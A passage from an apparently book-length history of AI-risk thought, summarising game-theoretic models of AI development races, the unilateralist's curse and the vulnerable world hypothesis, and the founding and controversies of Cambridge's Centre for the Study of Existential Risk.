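Extra rivals increase the danger in this model because a team with only a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe, while cutting corners still improves its chances as much as before. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines μ, although funders could favour approaches in which cutting corners helps little. They saw more hope in reducing enmity between teams, through shared discoveries and joint projects, and in persuading teams to merge.

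### Why knowing more can make things worse

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption of complete ignorance was close to the truth. AI researchers knew how much money and talent they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

If each team learns its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level becomes *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 knows it has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has little to lose and sets its safety at 0.1. A team with a capability of 0.8 would like to be careful, but it has to stay ahead of a weaker rival that takes more risks, so it sets its safety at only 0.4.

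If the teams know everyone's capabilities, only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team must lower its own to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.75 if enmity is 0.4.

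Averaging these choices over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, *e* = 1, two teams | μ = 1, *e* = 1, five teams | μ = 1, *e* = 0.4, two teams | μ = 3, *e* = 1, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 52% | 15% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 35% | 30% |

Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own when enmity is low and skill counts for little, but more dangerous when skill matters more. The formulas therefore only partly support the conclusion in Armstrong and colleagues' abstract that danger rises the more the teams know. If teams know only their own capabilities, a disaster usually requires all of them to be weak, which becomes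 unlikely as μ, the importance of skill, grows. If they know everyone's, two closely matched teams are enough to cause a disaster, even if both are strong.

In the private case, adding teams can lower the risk, although it usually raises it. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak.

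These results on information depend on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues hesitated to recommend secrecy because it makes trust and agreements harder to build. Later researchers have mostly used the model to study enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the case in which everyone's capability is known. A promise to share extreme profits makes losing to a rival less painful, which the model represents as lower enmity, *e*. If such promises cut enmity from 1 to 0.4, the risk with two teams and μ = 1 would fall from 67 to 35 per cent.

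### The unilateralist's curse

A problem would remain even without any enmity. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects them all, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person independently judges whether the step would do good, and takes it if he or she thinks it would.

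If each person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and each person's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone gets it wrong 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is 29 per cent with two people, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may be the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

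Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and only one had to think it harmless. They also mention Joseph Rotblat, who later ran the Pugwash conferences. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to do so.

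Under the proposed remedy, the "principle of conformity", people in this position should act alone less often, until the group no longer acts too often. They can discuss the evidence first, though this may spread the information they are worried about. They can require a larger apparent benefit before acting. If good and bad actions are equally common and most have modest effects, the best threshold is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. They can also defer to the group's decision even when they disagree with it.

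The curse also applies when one person can block something good. If a treaty needs every signature, the most pessimistic party can stop it alone, so conformity can mean agreeing to act as well as agreeing to hold back.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else, and argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. In the same model, whether this is right depends on how many of the possible steps are good. Suppose each step is worth either +1 or −1. If half are good, one person following their own judgement gains 0.34 on average, while five people who can each act alone gain only 0.21. If nine in ten are good, one person gains 0.74 and five gain 0.84, because five are less likely to miss a good step. Five do better than one once more than about 73 per cent of steps are good. The post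 may well be right about most of science. But if the bad steps could kill everyone, they are worth far less than −1, and a high proportion of good steps no longer makes up for them.

A developer may therefore build a dangerous AI out of honest optimism as well as rivalry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) combines the two worries. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

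### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The race model and the curse both start with a technology that is already dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if science eventually produced something that no ordinary society could survive. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

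Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which only large organisations can make. Physicists did not know this before they investigated, so he thinks humanity was lucky. If a million people could each destroy a city, and only one in 10,000 wanted to, a hundred cities would be destroyed.

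The hypothesis holds that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as Bostrom defines it, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore concerns global catastrophic risk, with extinction as the extreme case.

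He sorts the possible black balls by why people would use them:

- **Type 1:** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating, as when whichever country attacks first is safe.
- **Type 2b:** A great many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines global warming several times worse than the real thing.
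- **Type 0:** Everyone agrees to go ahead with a technology that carries a hidden danger.

Type 2b is a global version of Hardin's pasture. The race to the precipice fits type 2a, because a single winner can do all the damage. Bostrom illustrates this with a version of the Manhattan Project in which physicists calculate a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and need ten more years to be sure. They would presumably wait if they had no rival, but they might not if Hitler were possibly ahead of them.

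Giving up technology altogether would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe if it lasted. For general protection he looks to effective global governance and far more intensive policing, including real-time worldwide surveillance against type 1 dangers. These powers could also create a permanent tyranny, which would be another existential catastrophe by his definition. How much of that risk to accept depends on how likely a black ball is, which he doesn't estimate. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

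### From models to a research agenda

The models included factors that make a race dangerous, but provided no measurements of them. FHI's governance team, under Allan Dafoe, took up the task of measuring them. In 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, a long list of questions about how humanity could best manage the transition to advanced AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the agenda among studies of AI competition that contain no formal model, but many of the agenda's questions concern things the formal model had taken as given.

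Dafoe divided the agenda into three parts. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI will be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe. It includes the question behind μ, which is how much a developer gains by skimping on care. The second, AI politics, covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they are likely to behave, which bears on the number of rivals and their enmity. The third, ideal governance, covers the values and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate.

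In 2019, Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot added structural causes to the usual explanations for harm from AI, which are accidents and misuse. A cause is structural when the technology changes the incentives of people who are neither careless nor malicious. For example, a government might hand military decisions to fast but unreliable machines because it fears that its rivals will do so first. Safer software alone would not solve that problem, since the government would still have a reason to deploy it too early.

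In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Their question is a practical version of the dilemma in the unilateralist's curse.

Soon after the team left Oxford in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe moved to DeepMind and Ben Garfinkel took over. The centre trained researchers through fellowships and worked increasingly on what governments could do immediately. In 2023 its staff helped write a proposal to regulate the most capable AI systems through safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement. They also studied how governments could monitor AI chips. This research made it look more practical to check whether rivals were keeping an agreement, and it gave the centre something to offer officials who had never thought of AI as a race or a commons.

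### Voluntary rules work best in small groups

By 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had produced at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, nearly all of them voluntary. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), by the philosophers LaCroix and Mohseni, models when people would follow such rules.

LaCroix and Mohseni modelled 100 researchers who work in groups of up to 20. A researcher who follows the rules gives up a fraction, *c*, of what they have. If too few in a group comply, then with probability *r* everyone in that group loses a fraction, *m*. Researchers tend to copy others who are doing better, with occasional random changes. LaCroix and Mohseni found that compliance spreads more easily when *c* is small, when people believe failure is likely and would cause large losses, and when the groups are small.

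Group size matters because complying benefits a researcher only if that researcher's decision determines whether the group reaches the threshold. Suppose half of all researchers comply, a group needs half its members to comply to succeed, and failure reduces each member's expected payoff by 0.5. In a group of four, each decision is decisive 37.5 per cent of the time, so the expected benefit of complying is about 0.19. In a group of 20, those figures fall to 18 per cent and 0.09. If following the rule reduces a researcher's payoff by 0.1, only those in the small group have a reason to follow it.

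LaCroix and Mohseni therefore favour modest, separate agreements within laboratories or professional bodies over a single universal code. They also suggest that overstating the dangers may do less harm than understating them, since people respond to the risk they perceive. Acting on this suggestion would be risky for an institute whose influence depends on people believing it.

The result on group size depends on the assumption that each group's failure harms only its own members. That may be true of a laboratory's reputation, but a superintelligence that escaped from one laboratory would endanger all of them. When the danger is shared, the whole world is one large group, and LaCroix and Mohseni find voluntary rules weakest in large groups. The main model in *To regulate or not* (2019) confines the harm even further, to the careless developers themselves, who work faster and save money, though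 the paper discusses wider harm separately. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that researchers who choose to comply really do, so in their model nobody has to check.

### Two rivals can be worse than ten

The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, made the opposite assumption, that one careless developer can ruin everyone. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe that hits every player. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technology are more likely to win it.

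A player with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival lowers its chance of winning without making the world any safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions until they match the rival's. All the players end up equally reckless, at a level set by whichever of them most wants to win.

Polborn counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1. In his numerical example the keenest player values winning at 0.1, so it considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good. He then varies α, which measures how much an advantage in power matters. When α is 3, a player that is 10 per cent more powerful than its only rival wins 57 per cent of the time. When α is 30, it wins 95 per cent of the time. If the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, his formula gives these chances of catastrophe in the safest available equilibrium:

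| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

Players who want to avoid a catastrophe far more than they want to win may still run a 42 per cent risk of one. Each player weighs a small increase in risk against a large improvement in its chances of winning, and ignores the harm to others. Polborn notes that the risk could be even higher, because it is always also an equilibrium for every player to be completely reckless.

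Extra rivals reduce the danger in Polborn's model but increase it in the basic race to the precipice, the 2013 model. The models differ in who can cause the disaster. Only the winner can in the 2013 model, so a team with little chance of winning risks little by being careless. In Polborn's, any player's recklessness can kill everyone, including that player, however many rivals it has. The benefit of recklessness shrinks as the field grows, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. His result also requires that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. Whether regulators should welcome a third AI company or encourage two to merge therefore depends on whether a losing laboratory can still cause the catastrophe.

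### Scoring tragedies

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Dasdan, a software executive by background, tried to compare AI with other coordination failures on a single scale, the "Tragedy Index". He rated each case on five conditions: several independent actors, choices that harm others, an incentive to seek advantage, a better outcome for all if everyone held back, and serious obstacles to enforcement. Each condition was rated low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The index is the fifth root of the product of the five scores.

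Dasdan gives a score of 16 to hockey players who refuse to wear helmets, 100 to Hardin's pasture, and 1,000 each to climate change, bank runs and the nuclear arms race. The development of transformative AI scores 3,981 because Dasdan rated two conditions as high and three as extreme.

The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, and the scale exaggerates the differences between them. AI's score is four times that of climate change, though its average grade is only 0.6 of a step higher. Changing one of AI's ratings from extreme to high would cut its score to 2,512. Dasdan has computer-checked proofs of his theorems and the index's arithmetic, but these cannot show that the ratings are right. The index also rises with the benefits of cooperating, though larger benefits can make an agreement easier to keep.

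His analysis of repeated choices is more informative. He originally claimed in his main theorem that such tragedies persist, but the corrected version of November 2026 treats this as a hypothesis and works out when one simple agreement would hold. Under this agreement, everyone takes care until somebody is caught cheating, and from then on nobody does. The agreement holds if (1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*, where *G* is the immediate gain from cheating, *v* is what each party gains in every round from universal care, ψ is the chance of detection, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the parties value the future.

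For the ten developers in the commons example, *G* is 8 and *v* is 10. If they always detect cheating, the agreement holds whenever δ is at least 0.44, so even fairly impatient developers would keep it. If they detect only one case of cheating in ten, δ must be at least 0.89. Better inspection can make up for impatience. The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that the developers always expect another round. The 2013 race model has only one round, so the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating.

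### Races that can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh studied a race in which firms have time to react. They asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace that is slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. The firms race when the risk is low and wait for safety to catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more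 patient firms both make restraint more likely.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, but by only 5 per cent if they kept pace with safety, which advances at half their top speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant once they outpace safety. If that risk is below 5 per cent, both firms make more money on average by racing for ever than by keeping pace with safety. They wouldn't want an agreement to slow down even if someone could enforce it, so there is no commons problem between them. Their interests conflict with those of everybody else, who might consider a 4 per cent chance of disaster every year intolerable. This result assumes that the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would slow down more readily.

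Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they also conclude that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while before releasing them, a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, the teams cannot change course, so what they learn about each other affects only how much risk they take at the start. Here, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speeding up, and knowing this gives the rival a reason to hold back.

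## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

In 2011 few scientists other than the Oxford researchers who modelled an AI race took the danger seriously. On 30 August that year Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he feared machines more intelligent than people would wipe us out. A physicist in the audience described the talk the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She thought such machines were much further off than Tallinn believed and suggested making them depend on human bodies so that they would have to keep us, but admitted that she was "not taking this very seriously".

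Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen that summer with Huw Price, an Australian philosopher who was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor at Cambridge. Price asked what Tallinn was working on, and later recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew the argument, but he had never heard it from anyone with "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

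Price knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge. Rees had joined the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and the Pugwash conferences in the 1980s, and in 2003 he had published a book, *Our Final Century*, about how new technology might end civilisation. Price decided to act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. By the spring of 2012 the three were planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

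Tallinn had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. He has since divided his time between philanthropy, most of it for AI safety, and investment, including in AI companies such as DeepMind. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, he ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, followed by synthetic biology and then dangers nobody has thought of yet. He ranked nuclear war and climate change lower because he expected some people to survive them. He put AI first partly because he thought, as Bostrom had in 2002, that a safe superintelligence could help with the other dangers.

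His co-founders did not entirely share this view. Rees wrote mostly about biotechnology, and Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that the threat from AI seemed far-fetched compared with that from designer bacteria. The founders therefore gave the centre a broad subject, catastrophic risks from human technology. They left out asteroids and volcanoes, which other scientists had studied more thoroughly.

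The founders had different ideas of what the centre should do. At its tenth anniversary, according to CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled three visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would raise the subject's influence in the world, and one devoted to "hardcore" academic research. The centre has tried to be all three. Tallinn also remembered that in 2011 the field was short of money, talented researchers and reputation, and that academics needed to see all of these before they would commit to the subject. He could help with the money, while Price and Rees had more to offer on reputation.

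### Lending Cambridge's reputation

In one of the early discussions, Price told Rees that people regarded some of their topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since a poor reputation might be keeping scientists away from serious risks. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls the resulting plan a "reputational counterweight". The founders would use the names of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to make neglected topics more respectable. Researchers could then work out which ones needed attention and which they could safely ignore.

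The plan addressed a collective action problem among scientists. Suppose a strange warning has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and catching the danger early would be worth 10,000 units to the world. Looking into it is then worth 100 units on average. If a scientist loses 10 units of standing among colleagues by doing so, the world gains far more than the scientist loses. But the scientist bears the whole loss and gets hardly any of the benefit, so each scientist leaves the work to somebody else. A famous university can change this by making the work less embarrassing.

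In 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation agreed to fund a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. One of its five parts was about the culture of science. In their application the Cambridge researchers drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that scientists are under strong pressure to work within accepted theories. They conceded that most fringe ideas deserve their obscurity. Science usually recognises the good ones in the end, but a delay of decades might be disastrous if the idea is a warning.

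This led to a workshop at Trinity College in April 2017, which the centre ran with a Dublin project on disagreement between experts. The organisers invited several researchers they called "mavericks" to talk about working on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, also spoke. She has argued that the evidence people demand should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency doctors treat many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts demand strong evidence, even though some guilty people go free as a result, because they consider it worse to convict the innocent. Price wanted scientists to treat possible catastrophes the way emergency doctors treat chest pain.

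### The test of cold fusion

Price's favourite example, cold fusion, shows how hard this is to do well. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing at close to room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the effect and failed, and most physicists dismissed cold fusion as pseudoscience.

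Price thought the field had fallen into a "reputation trap", in which scientists ignored new results because the subject was discredited, and so it stayed discredited. He argued that even a 5 per cent chance of a new source of clean energy would justify a serious look, because a wasted search would use up some time and money, while overlooking a real effect might set progress back a generation.

That argument does not require belief in cold fusion, but Price came close to it. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Several critics bet against him at long odds. Price would win if, within three years, either Rossi or a Californian company, Brillouin Energy, produced evidence that made their claims more likely than not. By 2019 he had given up on Rossi, citing evidence of dishonesty, but still thought Brillouin's device was probably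 genuine. The three judges, all physicists, decided he had lost on both. They were more sympathetic to his more modest claim that the field deserved attention.

Google had meanwhile spent about $10 million investigating cold fusion. The scientists it funded reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect, though they had not managed to create all the conditions in which it was supposed to occur. Price was pleased that a respected company had looked at all. In 2022 he thought it at least 80 per cent likely that a Japanese company was right to claim its devices produced heat that chemistry could not explain. He asked readers to take a timeline from the company's own website as their evidence, and called deception "vanishingly unlikely". He also had other published reports in mind, but his judgement was generous for someone whom Rossi had already disappointed.

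Price was writing for himself and not for the centre, and his principle holds however his bets turned out. But it's easy to go from thinking a claim is worth checking to thinking it's probably true. Of the claims that only just reach a threshold of 5 per cent, about 95 in every 100 will be false, so an institution that lends its name to such claims must be ready to reject nearly all of them in public, or its name will soon lose its value. The person who championed a bad idea would bear only part of that loss. The rest would fall on everyone else who depends on the name, including colleagues working on better-supported risks.

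Google's cold fusion project is a better model than Price's bets. Its scientists took the claim seriously enough to test it, then published a negative result that sceptics could trust. Some of Price's opponents came from the rationalist community in Silicon Valley, where many people had worried about AI when that was disreputable. He offered to introduce them to cold fusion researchers who lived nearby, but none showed any interest.

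The strategy seems to have worked better for the centre's main subjects. When the biologist Lalitha Sundaram arrived as one of its first postdoctoral researchers, *Wired* had just run articles about "supermen saving the world" and the top ten risks, and she worried that outsiders would dismiss the centre as hype or a vanity project. By 2021 its researchers had published five papers in *Nature*'s family of journals within a few months, and Tallinn thought the field's reputation had greatly improved. He gave some of the credit to having "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in the same title. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and Covid-19 and rapid progress in AI would have made people listen anyway. But those events cannot explain why early-career scientists were willing to join before 2020, and Cambridge's name probably helped persuade them.

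### From a careless committee to a race

The founders at first described AI developers as people who needed to pay more attention. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2012 article in The Conversation, Price and Tallinn wrote that hundreds of developers around the world were still shaping AI's future "piece by piece". They found this encouraging because it meant that research could still make the outcome safer, but they did not ask whether the developers would have any reason to use that research.

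Price was less cheerful in 2013. He compared humanity to a fast-moving vehicle in unfamiliar country, with all the children in the back and "a very large and poorly organized committee" in charge. He called the committee short-sighted, if not actually reckless, and wanted everyone to put on seat belts. A respected research centre is a sensible remedy for short-sightedness, but it would do less about the ten developers in the commons example, who skip their safety work even though they know the losses this will cause. Research could stop them only by changing their estimate of those losses. If it showed that a developer who skipped the work would itself lose 12 units rather than 2, the loss would outweigh the gain of 10.

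By 2019 Tallinn was talking more about incentives. In the Palladium interview *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, he said that the world "doesn't provide incentives to do AI alignment". He wanted researchers to design better ones, and governments to be ready to regulate computing power, as they regulate nuclear materials, if AI began to get out of hand. He was not yet calling for the regulation itself. It is hard for an inspector to find out what program a computer is running, but a large concentration of chips uses so much energy that satellites can help to find it. Barnett and Scher at MIRI later relied on much the same point in their case for a halt.

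He doubted that governments could learn fast enough if advanced AI was only ten years away. With 50 or 70 years, he thought, people could reform institutions gradually and with little resistance, because hardly anyone fights over changes that far ahead. His middle estimate for AGI was the 2040s. He also worried that an arms race might lead states to assassinate one another's researchers, which would destroy the trust that any agreement needed.

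In the 2021 interview, Tallinn answered people who ask why we can't just turn a dangerous AI off. He compared the difficulty to nuclear disarmament, where countries join races because others have joined and then can't get out. He said we are increasingly "slaves to game theory" in AI as well. Companies give decisions to AI for the same reason they hire staff, to get more done before their competitors do. He feared this pressure would eventually produce organisations whose decisions no longer involved people.

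Tallinn thought agreements between institutions would be hard to reach, so he tried to build friendships between engineers first. He visited AI companies in different countries, talked to their researchers in the kitchen and introduced them to one another. This resembles the Pugwash method, except that the people he met mostly worked for companies, whose managers could overrule them. Tallinn had noticed that researchers were often more worried than their bosses. He hoped that a coalition of companies might promise to give up some profitable uses of AI, such as manipulating customers. The environmental movement and the repair of the ozone layer encouraged him.

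Neither Price nor Tallinn uses the word "commons" in these accounts. Price's committee might do better if its members simply looked where they were going. The race Tallinn describes has the same structure as Hardin's pasture, but he calls it a coordination problem. Others at Cambridge have warned that even talking about a "race" may help to start one.

### "Democratising Risk"

At the end of 2021, two of the field's own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre, criticised it at length in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should create as much happiness as possible by adding happy lives, and in this form of longtermism, effects on the far future can outweigh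 the needs of people alive today. Cremer and Kemp traced the approach to Bostrom's early papers and found it in most of the field's popular books.

Cremer and Kemp thought it unwise to base a subject that concerns everybody on values that few people hold. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also has consequences that many would find strange. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp proposed separating the study of what might kill people from arguments about which futures are worth having.

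Someone who cares only about people alive today can still worry about extinction. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and agree that many moral theories condemn extinction. They object to the rest of the definition of existential risk, the loss of humanity's "potential". Toby Ord had suggested making humanity safe first and then taking a long time to decide what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can protect that potential without first deciding, at least roughly, what it is.

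Their criticisms of method do not depend on anyone's ethics. In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argued that researchers in the field mostly list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study ordinary disasters also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response might make things worse. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, the spraying itself might not be a global catastrophe, but if a nuclear war interrupted it, the warming it had held back would arrive very quickly. A researcher who studied spraying and war separately could miss this.

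They also distrusted calculations of expected value that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations. If there is a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will live in the future, the expected number is 10^52. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would then be worth a trillion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so supporters of almost any project could claim that it was worth more than saving everyone on a continent.

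Finally, Cremer and Kemp criticised the belief that competition makes powerful technology inevitable. They asked why researchers who feared AI rarely proposed stopping it and instead favoured differential technological development, which requires predicting decades ahead which inventions will protect us. Their counterexample was weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention banned such methods and research seems to have dwindled. This evidence is helpful but limited, because weather weapons had never worked very well and states lost little by giving them up. A state might lose much more by renouncing advanced AI. The criticism is also partly out of date, since MIRI now campaigns for a halt.

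Price had argued that a false positive about cold fusion does little harm, but Cremer and Kemp showed why a false alarm about extinction could do much more. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they then kept, and fear of nuclear war helped leave the decision to launch American nuclear weapons with one person. A warning that everyone may die could justify almost anything, including the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Cremer and Kemp wanted ordinary citizens to deliberate about such choices before experts and donors made them.

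They also worried about the donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million for work on AI risk, biosecurity and other global catastrophic risks. The Cambridge centre had a technology millionaire as a co-founder and Elon Musk on its advisory board. Rich donors had eased the field's shortage of money but had also gained a large say in which dangers researchers studied and which remedies they considered.

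### The replies, and the centre up to 2026

Much of the argument that followed was about how the field had treated its critics. In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. They had disagreed with colleagues about whether to publish it and whether funders would punish them or their institutions. A later post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique and very not*, alleged that several senior figures had tried to prevent publication. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and supplies many of the field's donors and staff.

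Some members answered that the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked who else had suffered for speaking out. The critics replied that people who had kept quiet would not appear on any list. Both points are fair, which makes the question almost impossible for outsiders to settle. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer revisited the reasons for the paper, which she and Kemp had hoped would give "breathing space to alternative approaches". The essay appeared soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

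Neither Kemp nor the centre seems to have suffered the feared punishment. Kemp kept his post, and CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a university directory, lists him as a research associate. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also helped to found, later gave the centre $1 million. The centre's leaders already agreed with Kemp on much about method. At the anniversary discussion that same December, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director, said he preferred to ask how a warmer climate would make other dangers worse. He thought "how could climate change kill everyone" was the wrong question. Rees wanted more research on climate outcomes that were perhaps less than 5 per cent likely but 20 times as bad as the ordinary one. At 5 per cent, such an outcome adds as much expected harm as a certain ordinary one.

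By about 2020, the centre was working on biological risks, the global environment, AI and the general management of extreme technological risk (*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*). AI work also spread to other parts of the university. Price was academic director of a sister institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from 2016 to 2021. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up the institute and later left CSER to direct a separate Cambridge programme (AI: Futures and Responsibility, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*).

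The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *University of Cambridge*, says that the institute funded a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. The centre had said it could not have recruited him without that support, so a decade after its founding it still relied on a donor with close ties to one of its founders. By May 2026 its director was S.M. Amadae, a political theorist who had written a critical history of game theory. That month Cambridge helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons, according to the university's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*.

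## The Future of Life Institute

Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston two years after he helped to plan the Cambridge centre. His co-founders were the cosmologist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They launched it at MIT on 24 May 2014 with a public discussion chaired by the actor Alan Alda. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), the panel covered synthetic biology, genetics, jobs, autonomous weapons and the long-term future of AI.

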